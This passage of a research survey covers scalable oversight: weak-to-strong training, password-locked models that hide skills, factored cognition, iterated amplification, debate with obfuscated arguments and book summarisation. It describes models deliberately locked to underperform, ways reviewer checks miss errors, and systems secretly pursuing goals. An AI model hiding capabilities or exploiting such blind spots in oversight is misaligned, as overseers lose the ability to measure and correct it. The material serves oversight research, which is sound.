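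The supervisor's knowledge raises the limit on what weak supervision could achieve. The students averaged 75.1% before training. Weak supervision added 7.4 percentage points, while correct labels added 11.2. A student that correctly answered every question that either the supervisor or the copy could answer would have gained 14.1 points.

Goel and colleagues also checked whether students learn more from supervisors that make different mistakes. They measured similarity as agreement beyond chance:

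κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two independent models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions will agree on 82% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.5. Students gained much more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisor, with a correlation of −0.85. The correlation weakened to −0.35 after Goel and colleagues controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two models, so similarity itself explains much less of the gain than the −0.85 suggests. They acknowledge that they have not shown causation. In a separate comparison of 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, which would leave them with less to teach one another.

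### Gains without any pretraining

In some theoretical settings, students beat their supervisors without any pretraining. Yao and colleagues discuss several such results, including one by Medvedev and colleagues (2025) on random feature networks. The first layer of such a network stays at its random starting values, and training adjusts only the output layer. The student is larger than its supervisor and can represent patterns the supervisor cannot. Early stopping, a form of regularisation, keeps the student from learning many of the supervisor's errors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) shows that a nonlinear student can outperform its linear supervisor. Awano and Suzuki describe this result, too, as assuming no knowledge from pretraining.

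These results show that pretraining cannot be necessary for every kind of student and concept. Yao and colleagues call it "fundamentally necessary", but they acknowledge this in their discussion of the literature by limiting the claim to language models. A network's architecture and the timing of its training can favour the truth when the truth is a pattern the network can learn from scratch. Many simple classification tasks may involve such patterns, but judging whether a long proof is valid probably does not.

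### Hidden skills and missing skills

Whether a student outperforms its supervisor is therefore only weak evidence of whether the student had latent knowledge. To find a better test, researchers need models whose hidden skills they already know about, such as those Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*.

Greenblatt and colleagues say a model has a skill if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A reasonable prompt cannot itself supply the skill, so it may ask the model to imitate a professional translator but may not include a French–English dictionary. A skill is hidden from people who do not know which prompt works. To create hidden skills, the researchers fine-tuned models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the skills without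 the password.

For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. A model cannot learn to program from one example, so it must already have had the skill. This reasoning underlies the criterion that latent skills need few examples.

Recovery also spread between subjects. When Greenblatt and colleagues locked a model's coding and mathematics abilities together, good examples from one subject improved performance in both, even if each subject had its own password. This spillover is arguably better evidence of elicitation than recovery from a small number of examples, because coding solutions contain little of the mathematics that the model recovered. However, examples from a subject that the researchers had never locked did little to unlock the others.

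A latent skill can look absent if recovering it takes many examples. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, recovery took a few hundred examples, even though the model already had the skill. Each answer is a choice among four options, so it conveys at most two bits of information, far less than a whole program does. In a toy task, unlocking a hidden skill took two to four times as much data in small models that had learned to hide it from the start of training as in models that had learned to hide it later.

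Poor supervision can also fail to bring out a skill the model already has. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained a student model on examples from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the student did better than Llama 7B but often much worse than the student could with the password. Adding more examples did not close the gap. Someone who did not know about the password might have concluded that the student had reached its limit.

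The opposite mistake is to treat a new skill as latent because the model learned it quickly. Greenblatt and colleagues note that in ordinary fine-tuning studies, it is often unclear whether training elicited a skill or taught it again. Awano and Suzuki's student model is a borderline case. It learns quickly because it already represents the right subspace, but it did not represent the feature itself before training.

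Skills that arise naturally may be harder to recover than the ones in these experiments, because Greenblatt and colleagues specifically trained most of their models to perform the hidden tasks well. According to *The Elicitation Game*, which tests elicitation methods on similar models, people have sometimes elicited latent capabilities long after a model's release. A failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a skill is absent, unless the same method has already recovered comparable skills elsewhere.

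Nobody could write even the one good example for a skill beyond any person's. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried rewarding correct answers instead, which requires someone or something to recognise a correct answer without having to produce it. This recovered most of the hidden coding skill. It worked much less well in mathematics when the locked model was imitating a very weak one, because the model rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

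## How is competence assembled from steps a person can check?

Rewarding correct answers teaches a model little when it almost never produces one, and is impossible when nobody can recognise one. Decomposition can avoid both problems because people judge the parts of an answer instead of the whole.

Assembling competence this way relies on factored cognition, the idea that people can do difficult intellectual work as many small, mostly independent tasks, each done by someone who doesn't know the big picture. *Factored Cognition*, by the research organisation Ought, explains it with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes to answer a question about an unfamiliar area of physics, and you can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each but work so fast that you see their answers at once. If each copy can call on another 100 copies, about 2,500 hours of thought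 go into your answer. But nobody thinks for longer than 15 minutes, and it is an open question which tasks stay out of reach as a result.

Ought tested a small part of the idea on arguments about film reviews and published the results in 2020. Each participant saw a single step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. Participants could identify some of the invalid arguments by spotting an implausible step.

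### Iterated amplification

Using thousands of workers for every question would be far too slow. Iterated amplification uses a slow procedure of this kind to produce training data for a fast model. It involves a person, H, and a model, X:

1. H receives a question and asks X a subquestion. After seeing the answer, H chooses the next one.
2. After a fixed number of subquestions, H combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
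3. Training adjusts X to give that combined answer directly.
4. H starts again with the improved X.

The first two steps are the amplification, since H working with several copies of X can do more than X alone. The third is distillation, which means training a model to directly give the answers that a slower procedure produced. To save H's time, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to imitate H's choices and use it to generate most of the data.

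One of their test problems shows how this can start from almost nothing. A machine shuffles 64 cards the same way every time, and the task is to find where a given card will be after some number of shuffles, up to 63. H can look up the effect of a single shuffle. To find where a card will be after 13 shuffles, H asks X where it will be after 6, then asks where a card in that position will be after 6 more, and looks up the effect of the last shuffle.

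At first X answers at random, so it can't help H work out 13 shuffles. But H can work out two or three shuffles unaided, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X's answers to work out four to seven shuffles, and X learns those too. The range roughly doubles at each stage, so five stages are enough to reach 63 shuffles. By the end, X answers without splitting the question.

If X imitated the combined system perfectly and the process went on forever, the result would be what Christiano calls HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question with help from a machine that answers exactly as that person would with help from the same machine. This forms an endless tree of people consulting copies of themselves. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes said the underlying idea is that a good answer is the one a person would give with more thought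 and resources.

Christiano wrote in *Humans consulting HCH* that HCH was his best precise model of a person's "enlightened judgment", but also "pretty problematic". No real system can be HCH. A commenter there pointed out that each further level of the tree needs another round of training, so a trained model can only get closer to it. HCH is still useful for thinking about where competence comes from, because everything the tree can do comes from one person's judgement, applied many times.

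### Five algorithmic tasks

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, using a hand-written program in place of the person. The last column shows how many times they consulted that program.

| Task | Typical question | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where is this card after 13 shuffles? | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of this variable, defined from earlier ones? | 6,000 |
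| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that fit a pattern? | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains this point? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps separate two points in a network? | 24,000 |

The baseline was ordinary supervised learning, trained on the true answers to the full questions. Iterated amplification trained without those answers, yet it solved the tasks with at worst a modest slowdown. It needed about twice as much computation per question, because producing each training answer required running both models between 3 and 10 times. Using each answer about ten times in training kept the computation from being higher.

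X began with random parameters, so it had no latent knowledge to elicit. The experiment is therefore unusually clean evidence that training can build competence out of steps. However, accuracy fell slightly as questions needed more levels of splitting, because a correct answer at one level depends on several correct answers from the level below.

However, the program already contained a correct method for every task. Anyone who knows how to halve the number of shuffles knows, in principle, how to solve the whole problem. X mainly gained speed, since running the decompositions directly would have been inefficient on all five tasks.

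The toy tasks left open whether people can split real problems, and they also avoided the difficulty of predicting subquestions. X must train on every kind of subquestion that H might ask, and Christiano and colleagues chose their questions so that the set already included the subquestions. Someone designing a system for real research would have to work out in advance what those subquestions might be.

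Christiano and colleagues expect decomposition to work on real tasks. To compare two designs for a transit system, for example, a person could ask copies of the model about construction costs, likely use, and the groups each design would serve badly, then weigh the answers. The split does not have to be efficient, because an answer from ten copies is worth training on even if it is only 10% better than one copy's. They also point out that human organisations often outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting incentives, which copies of a model would not have. I find this persuasive as a reason to expect some improvement from each round of training, but less persuasive about many rounds, which also require that errors do not grow faster than the gains.

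### Using assistants to judge the result

A person may be able to judge a result even if they can't split up the work that produced it. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed splitting up only the judging. In ordinary reward modelling, an agent's reward is a prediction of human approval. In recursive reward modelling, agents the person has already trained on simpler tasks help to evaluate the next agent.

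Suppose someone wants to train an agent to write fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take too long, so one assistant summarises the plot, another checks the grammar, and another describes how the characters develop. The person uses these reports to judge the novel. Each assistant's job is easier than writing the novel, and the person can train each one in the same way, with further assistants if necessary.

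Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling use the helpers' work differently. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes iterated amplification as training the next model to reproduce the helpers' combined answer, which stands in for the correct one. In recursive reward modelling, earlier agents only help produce the feedback that trains the new agent, so an agent learning to write novels can use methods that nobody broke into steps. Decomposition supplies the training signal, but the agent's competence may come from pretraining or from trial and error.

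Leike and colleagues assume that for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. They compare this to mathematical problems whose solutions are quick to check but seem hard to find, such as planning a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once. They acknowledge that the assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer can be as hard as giving one. Asking for an explanation as well usually makes judging easier than producing again.

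The evaluation also has to cover everything that matters. If no assistant checks whether the novel is plagiarised, training may reward plagiarism. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to split the evaluation and another look for what the split omits. They leave open whether one generation of assistants' mistakes lead to larger ones in the next. If training could keep those mistakes within bounds, one could argue that the whole series of agents is trustworthy by reasoning similar to mathematical induction, with each agent's trustworthiness following from that of the one before.

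### Summarising whole books

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) applied decomposition to summarising novels that averaged over 100,000 words. The models, fine-tuned from the GPT-3 family, could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, so a program split each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the whole book. To help with continuity, its input also included summaries of earlier parts of the story.

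People gave feedback on individual steps by writing example summaries and comparing pairs of the model's attempts, using only the text the model was given. Reading and summarising a whole book took over 13 hours, more than 50 times as long as one of these smaller tasks. Judging was also quicker than writing, as Leike and colleagues had assumed. Once someone had read a passage, comparing two summaries took about a minute and a half, and writing one took about four minutes.

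For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose the 40 most popular books of 2020, which were too recent to be in the model's training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's on a scale from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. The human summaries sometimes received the same scores but were much better on average. The model's summaries often read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir did not mention that he had been president.

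Whole-book summaries also scored lower than any of the individual steps. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors accumulating from one level of the tree to the next. Raters could not easily correct these errors because they judged each higher-level summary against only the summaries below it, not the book, so a false statement that survived the first level looked like a fact. Raters also agreed with one another less when the summaries they were given were less coherent, so poor summaries at lower levels weakened the training signal at higher ones.

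Training on the upper levels of the tree did not help as expected. A model trained only on the opening section of each book, with one round of combining, did about as well on whole books as one trained on the full tree. This is partly encouraging, since it means skill at the lower levels transferred upwards. But the last model Wu and colleagues trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than its predecessor, and they could not explain why.

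The experiment shows that people can train a model to summarise books they have not read. It does not show superhuman competence, because people who had read the books wrote better summaries. Wu and colleagues also left out the distillation step, so no model learned to summarise a whole book in one step.

### Decomposition since 2021

Later work has applied decomposition to a wider range of tasks. In 2022, Ought published a tutorial on writing "recipes", programs that tell a language model how to break a task into parts. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey, distinguishes splits that people design from splits that models help to design. A fixed list of subtasks suits a familiar process, such as designing, writing, reviewing and testing software, but it cannot adapt to an unusual problem. Letting the model choose the split is more flexible, but it gives the model the job that Christiano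 and colleagues first assigned to the person, and the model can leave out a question that would expose a mistake.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which AI-written critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries of texts. The experiment tested a single layer of the kind of help with judging that Leike and colleagues had in mind.

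Process supervision, which trains a model on judgements of its individual reasoning steps, has also had some success. But according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the evidence comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where individual steps often have verifiable answers. The review considers it premature to rank this method against recursive reward modelling or debate for AI agents doing open-ended work. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) notes that splitting up questions can make a model's stated reasoning more faithful to how it reached its answer, but that subtasks can go wrong when they are vague or lose their context. It treats which tasks split usefully as an open question. For tasks that do not, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes asking specialists only to rule out wrong answers within their own field.

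### The arithmetic of long chains

A simple probability model illustrates how errors can accumulate, as they did in the book summaries. If an argument has n necessary steps, and each is independently wrong with probability e, the chance that all are right is (1 − e)ⁿ. With 100 steps that are each 99% reliable, the chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Checking helps a great deal. If checks catch a fraction c of the errors, and someone corrects every error they catch, the formula becomes:

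P(all steps correct) = (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

If checks catch nine in ten errors, the error rate per step drops from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of getting all 100 steps right rises to about 90%. The table shows the same calculation for other lengths, with steps that are 99% reliable before checking.

| Number of steps | No checks | Checks catch 90% of errors | Checks catch 99% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
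| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

To be equally reliable, an argument ten times as long needs checks that miss errors a tenth as often. Splitting a problem into more steps helps only if the steps become easier to get right, or to check, by enough to make up for the larger number of them. The split itself can also be wrong. A single error matters less in a book summary than in a proof, because a summary with one wrong detail may still be useful.

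The catch rate depends on both the check and the person carrying it out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) states its guarantees in terms of how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person performs the check incorrectly. If each rate is at most 5%, a false claim gets through at most about 10% of the time, which matches the nine-in-ten figure above. The method does not supply these rates, so users have to estimate them.

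The weakest assumption is that errors are independent. When errors tend to occur together, the chance that a whole chain is correct can be higher than the formula gives. In the extreme case, where the steps are either all right or all wrong, 100 steps that are each 99% reliable will all succeed 99% of the time. Correlation does harm when people rely on repeated checks. Two independent checks that each catch 90% of errors will together catch 99%, but if both reviewers miss the same errors, the second adds nothing. If one error in twenty is of a kind no reviewer notices, the chance of getting all 100 steps right cannot rise above about 95%, however many reviewers there are.

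*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons to expect shared mistakes when AI agents do research. The agents may share parameters and training data, the human reviewers may share biases, and separate pieces of research may rest on the same assumption. Its example is ten papers that each offer evidence that a new model is not secretly pursuing its own goals. Suppose, for illustration, that each paper has a 10% chance of being misleading. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. But if they share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all ten would mislead if it were false, that chance is at least 5%.

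Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods, including iterated amplification and debate, have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain answers that are related in this way. The methods also rely on one person being able to judge each subtask correctly, but in research, experts will continue to disagree about some subtasks. Decomposition can still help if those subtasks are easier to judge than the original question.

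Training can also make the checks less useful. If the model is trained on reviewers' approval, it learns to avoid the mistakes they catch, and the ones that remain are those they miss. Reviewers who caught 90% of mistakes before training may catch a much smaller share afterwards, even if the model makes fewer mistakes overall.

### How much the helper already knew

In the 2018 experiment, the model started with no knowledge, and the program that split the questions contained the method. In the book experiment, however, most of the skill had to come from the model that summarised the passages, because cutting a novel into passages takes no insight.

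Wu and colleagues found signs that the model drew on more than the passages. When they gave it a version of *Harry Potter* with many of the characters renamed, it still rendered "you-know-who" as Voldemort, although that character had been renamed too. Its summary of a *Hunger Games* prequel included characters who appear only in the original trilogy. Knowledge from pretraining filled a gap in the first case and introduced an error in the second, so neither summary came entirely from steps that a person had checked.

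They also tried using GPT-3 to answer questions about books from the summaries, but it did extremely well even without them. They used a different model for the published test so that the score would depend more on what the summaries contained.

The model's ability affected the quality of the summaries even when the way of splitting books stayed the same. When a 6-billion-parameter model replaced the 175-billion-parameter one, the score on a standard measure of word overlap with reference summaries fell from 41.5 to 36.8.

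Wu and colleagues also changed the task at each step while using the same model. The model had to answer a particular question about the book, or pass on any relevant information, instead of writing a general summary. In a sample of 100 cases, the final text contained a correct answer 29 times, while the ordinary summaries did so 10 times. The sample was small and the researchers judged the answers themselves, but the difference suggests that what people ask at each step matters too.

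Decomposition also let the model handle books about 60 times longer than the text it could take in at once. This is a real gain in competence, but only in the length of text the model could work with. It could already make sense of a page of fiction, and the experiment never required it to understand a passage that its human raters could not.

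## What happens to expertise that resists being broken into steps?

Some understanding doesn't break down into steps that a novice could judge. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano distinguish between knowing something by reasoning through its implications step by step, as in logic or computation, and knowing it by learning from data. For example, a physicist may learn from years of practice to sense which approach to a problem will get messy, and she may be right without being able to explain why. Barnes and Christiano think experts can be justifiably 90% confident in many more answers than they could defend in a reasonable time with an argument whose every step a layperson could check.

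Reading involves skill that is hard to break into steps. In an experiment, Ought (2020) used a film review that calls a group of activists "kids" and "brats". Someone who has read the whole review can tell that the critic means immature adults, but someone who sees only the phrases containing those words may well think the film is about high-school students. Remarks throughout the review point to adults, such as a mention that one of the group is a college graduate, but Ought found it hard to condense them into a short quotation that would correct the mistake.

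### Can many small reasoners reach an idea that none of them has?

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a version of this problem in a written exchange with Christiano in 2018. He imagined copies of an agent that knows arithmetic, can learn algebra within a day, and stops running when the day ends. He asked how any number of these copies could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that depends on second derivatives. He chose this example because he could think of no everyday metaphor that would explain the method well enough for someone to use it.

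Yudkowsky allowed that the copies might succeed by carrying out the steps of a larger program without understanding it. But then their good judgement would not protect anyone, since they could not tell whether the program was using the idea for good or ill. The system as a whole would be competent, but no one would be overseeing it.

Christiano replied that his plan did not assume that trustworthy parts always make a trustworthy whole. He thought systems become dangerous through particular kinds of optimisation. He wanted to start with weak agents that did none of these kinds, combine them in a way that increased their ability without introducing such optimisation, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning agents could still carry out harmful optimisation together, and that the plan would fail if they did.

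Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about how far amplification could go. In AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, search improves the moves and the rules of the game determine who won. Yudkowsky contrasted this with a Go network that improves only by running for longer and learning from its own output. Once extra running time stops helping, that network has no outside feedback to improve from. Christiano accepted that amplification cannot do better than letting a person think for as long as she likes. He expected that people working for only a short time each would still eventually reach good enough answers to the questions that matter.

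Yudkowsky's other main objection was that imitating a person exactly is harder than outperforming them, just as a program that beats a Go master is easier to build than one whose games a scholar would mistake for the master's. He liked the idea that an exact copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the original, but he thought an AI able to imitate people that well would already be powerful enough to be dangerous. Christiano agreed that he could not rely on perfect imitation. He hoped instead that a stronger overseer could inspect a weaker agent's reasoning, and that other techniques would catch rare failures. He wrote that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

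Yudkowsky ended by doubting that the approach could work unless someone already had a superintelligence they could trust, but he remained enthusiastic about Christiano's research. Christiano thought their dispute about competence was over whether people can break cognitive work into parts, and he wanted to settle it by testing concrete tasks.

### People with ten minutes or a partial view

In one such test, relay programming, participants collaborated on programming puzzles in the style of Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems for programmers. One problem there is to find the smallest cube whose digits have exactly five arrangements that are cubes. Ought (2018) did not make participants split problems into questions and answers, because it wanted to see how they would choose to split them.

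*solving math problems by relay* describes a relay in which each person had ten minutes. At that rate, a puzzle that takes one programmer five hours would need thirty turns, even if nobody lost time reading earlier notes. One problem needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a participant could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. This worked because someone had already seen that the test was needed. A discussion of the experiment treats single trials like this as small data points that cannot settle whether factored cognition works.

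Ought's film-review experiment gives more detailed evidence. An Ought employee read a review, made a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. Another person who had read the review added quotations as rebuttals. Participants separately estimated how likely each step was to be valid, although many judged more than one step of the same argument. Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed. The main analysis covered 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Ought collected 2,722 judgements across the whole experiment.

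The table gives the results at the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping at least 80% of accepted claims true.

| What participants judged | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| The claim with subclaims and quotations | 91% | 42% | 69% |

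Ought chose these settings after seeing the data, so the figures probably overstate how well the method works. For arguments with subclaims, two other settings were 59% and 55% accurate, while rejecting every claim would have been 51% accurate. The best setting came close to letting the most sceptical participant veto a step. The results also do not show whether adding subclaims helped.

Ought examined the mistakes at a setting that accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones. In eight of the nine false acceptances, participants overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. In one case, the main claim was that a reviewer was pleased about a banned film's political message, but the subclaims established only that he was pleased the film was spreading. Six of the 12 rejected true claims had ambiguous or indirect evidence. For example, a critic may spend two paragraphs describing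 what makes a film avant-garde without using the word, and a few short quotations will not convey the overall effect.

These cases support the argument about tacit expertise, but mistakes in writing the claims and arguments also contributed to eight of the 12 failures. Ought concluded that the method was brittle because participants disagreed so much, though it expected larger arguments and rebuttals with explanations to help. Larger arguments might capture more of a review's context but would also give participants more steps to misjudge.

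### Knowledge that no checkable argument reaches

Even perfect judges could not recover knowledge that no argument expresses. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* gives the example of people who have invented machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. They could train a model on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it might accurately predict the planets' motion for many days ahead. They could check the predictions against the sky, but even if the predictions were accurate, they would not know what the model had learned about why planets move.

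Christiano introduced the term "inaccessible information" in 2020. He calls information accessible if people can check it directly, or if a model trained on things they can check would also report it correctly. For example, a model trained to predict events a day ahead might also predict them a month ahead. All other information is inaccessible. A model that predicts what Alice will say may represent what she is thinking, but nobody can check its account of her thoughts. Training it to give plausible accounts could reward whatever its trainers find believable, which is the same problem as the human simulator.

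Christiano worried that knowledge that resists being broken into steps would give some systems a competitive advantage. He imagined a company that makes every decision by running a trial and measuring the result. It would use up everything it could not measure, including customers' goodwill and the quality of its code, and would lose to competitors with better judgement. A system that used only what it could justify in checkable steps would have a similar weakness. He expected amplification to eventually miss some important knowledge, which the model distilled from it would then lack too.

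For this to threaten people, the missing knowledge must matter, and some rival AI must be able to use it for a goal that conflicts with human goals. Christiano thought the second condition might be easy to meet, because people need their AI to track their long-term welfare specifically, while a dangerous system could pursue any ambitious goal that its training made measurable. He didn't estimate how much competence a decomposed system would lose. He also thought every approach to AI safety faced the same difficulty, and he still considered iterated amplification the best concrete strategy.

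### Arguments with an error that nobody can find

Decomposition can also fail when a wrong answer can be argued for in checkable steps. Barnes and Christiano encountered this while testing debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. In their experiments, people played the debaters and argued about physics problems. The debaters split their arguments into smaller claims, and the judge looked at only a few of them. Barnes and Christiano hoped that an honest debater would direct the judge to the opponent's mistake.

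Dishonest debaters could often produce long arguments that both sides knew were wrong, though neither knew where the mistake was. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments.

A simplified case uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. Fast tests can show that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater argues that it is prime by dividing the possible factors into a thousand ranges and claiming, for each range, that it contains no factor. At most two of these claims are false. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but cannot point to a false claim without factoring the number. Even if the judge could check a range outright, checking one at random would have at most a 1 in 500 chance of exposing the mistake.

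Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than checking the proof behind the fast test. They found the physics arguments harder to dismiss. Honest arguments were also long, reaching around 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure about a single claim. An honest debater might find the opponent's approach suspicious but be able to cite only her experience with similar problems. Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors.

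Iterated amplification has a corresponding weakness, because a person might split a question into subquestions that the model cannot answer. The resulting tree of subquestions could look just like a good one unless someone examined all of it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a long argument only if it is small enough to search for errors, or robust enough that a few errors would not overturn it. They believe many important decisions rest on arguments that meet neither condition.

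### Estimating where the error might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose rules under which the honest side does not have to find the error:

1. One AI, the prover, splits its answer into subclaims.
2. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and bets that its probability is too high or too low.
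4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

At each stage, the prover gains if it bets in the right direction, and gains more the further off the estimator was. Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the same thing happens at the next level, the estimate will be off by about 0.01. The prover therefore gains very little from an error it cannot locate.

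The same defence could defeat a true argument, because a dishonest estimator could spread small doubts over many subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, then:

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ · ε

When ρ is small, minor doubts about the subclaims add up to only minor doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4%, even if the errors tend to occur together. A proof that needs all fifty of its lemmas has a ρ of 50, so a 1% doubt about each lemma could mean a 50% doubt about the theorem.

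Stability also affects how many debates training requires. Developers would need on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal, where d is the number of levels. With three levels, that is 64 debates if ρ is 4 and 125,000 if ρ is 50. A three-level tree with fifty lemmas at each level also has 125,000 paths, so for such a proof the new rules do no better than challenging lemmas at random.

The theorem requires stability only so that the honest prover can win. An honest estimator can, on average, defeat false arguments even if they are unstable, but the protocol will also reject true arguments if every available way to decompose them is unstable. The honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano describe would probably be among these, since an error in any one of many claims could undermine them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof checker for mathematical claims and reserving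 debate for questions that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

The protocol is also suited only to arguments that split into a few parts at a time, because the bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of q · 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. That factor is 128 for two subclaims and more than ten billion for ten. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in how an earlier version defined stability. The results are theoretical, and it is an open question whether language models trained under these rules would behave as predicted.

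### Learned intuition in the smallest steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that an honest prover can already answer every subclaim in its argument. Their protocol gives the prover a reason to report those answers honestly but does not explain how the prover came to know them. Some answers may come from further reasoning, while others may be closer to a reader's sense that "brats" refers to adults.

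Barnes and Christiano accept that people may have to rely on such judgements. Where no small or robust argument is available, they see two options. Researchers could find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably locate errors. Otherwise, people would need to be able to trust the representations and rules of thumb that a model learned from data, without checking them through debate each time. The evidence for an intuition would then be its record on similar questions. Christiano has described human intuition similarly, as something people build up over a long time and can defend mainly by pointing to how well it has predicted things.

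*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a stricter standard held by some researchers, who hope that every answer people rely on will ultimately rest on something a human fully understood, with little deference to the model. This standard keeps the steps checkable, but a system following it would have to give up any skill that nobody can explain.

If the smallest steps may rest on intuition, decomposition alone can't fully explain where competence comes from. The individual steps depend on latent knowledge, and decomposition adds a way of combining them. The two approaches to oversight then differ mainly in how large a question overseers trust the model to answer by itself. In weak-to-strong training this can be the whole question, while in decomposition the model answers smaller questions and a person judges what the answers establish together.

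Smaller questions make it easier to measure how often the model is right. It is easier to look up the ages of a film's characters than to settle whether the film is politically progressive. However, splitting a question can remove the context that made the intuition reliable, as it did when participants saw two phrases instead of the whole review. If nobody can find the answers even to the smaller questions, the supervisor again has to work out whether the model's answers reflect its knowledge or a prediction of what she will believe.

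## How do training loops turn slow, verified reasoning into fast judgement?

Some intuition starts out as slow reasoning. A child adds 7 and 8 by counting on her fingers until, after enough sums, she simply knows that the answer is 15. Developers can do something similar to a model by having it work problems out slowly, keeping the good results and training it to produce them directly. The distillation step of iterated amplification is one version of this. In general form, where πᵢ is the model after i rounds, each round works like this:

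1. An improvement operator uses πᵢ to produce better answers than πᵢ gives by itself, for example by searching, reasoning at length or making many attempts.
2. A filter, such as a proof checker or an answer key, discards some of these answers.
3. Training adjusts the model to give the remaining answers directly, which produces πᵢ₊₁.

Let aᵢ be the model's accuracy, and let eᵢ be the accuracy it would have if the surviving answers replaced its own. Then:

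aᵢ₊₁ = aᵢ + c · (eᵢ − aᵢ)

Here c is the share of the gap that training closes. It has the same formula as the performance gap recovered in weak-to-strong training, but in this case the student learns from answers better than its own, so it only has to approach its teacher.

Progress requires eᵢ to be higher than aᵢ and c to be above zero. Once the operator no longer improves on the model, the loop has reached what Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* calls a "fixed point". The model may still be far from perfect. For example, a search limited to moves the model rates highly will never find a winning sacrifice that the model rates very low. *Mind the Gap* (2024) found that language models improving themselves without new information typically stop gaining after two or three rounds, whatever their capacity. This may be because their attempts become less varied as they settle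 on wrong answers to some questions.

### Expert iteration on Hex

In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) tested a method they called expert iteration on a nine-by-nine version of the board game Hex. One player tries to connect the top and bottom edges of the board with a chain of stones, and the other tries to connect the left and right edges. The slow "expert" was a tree search, which simulated many games to estimate how good each move was, concentrating on the moves that had done well so far. The fast "apprentice" was a neural network that chose a move without looking ahead.

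At first the search had no network to guide it and finished its simulated games with random moves. Anthony and colleagues used it to run 10,000 simulated games from each of 100,000 positions, then trained a network to match the results. After three more batches of the same size, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from, so c was close to 1.

The network then guided a new search by adding a bonus to each move's usual score:

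bonus = 100 · p / (n + 1)

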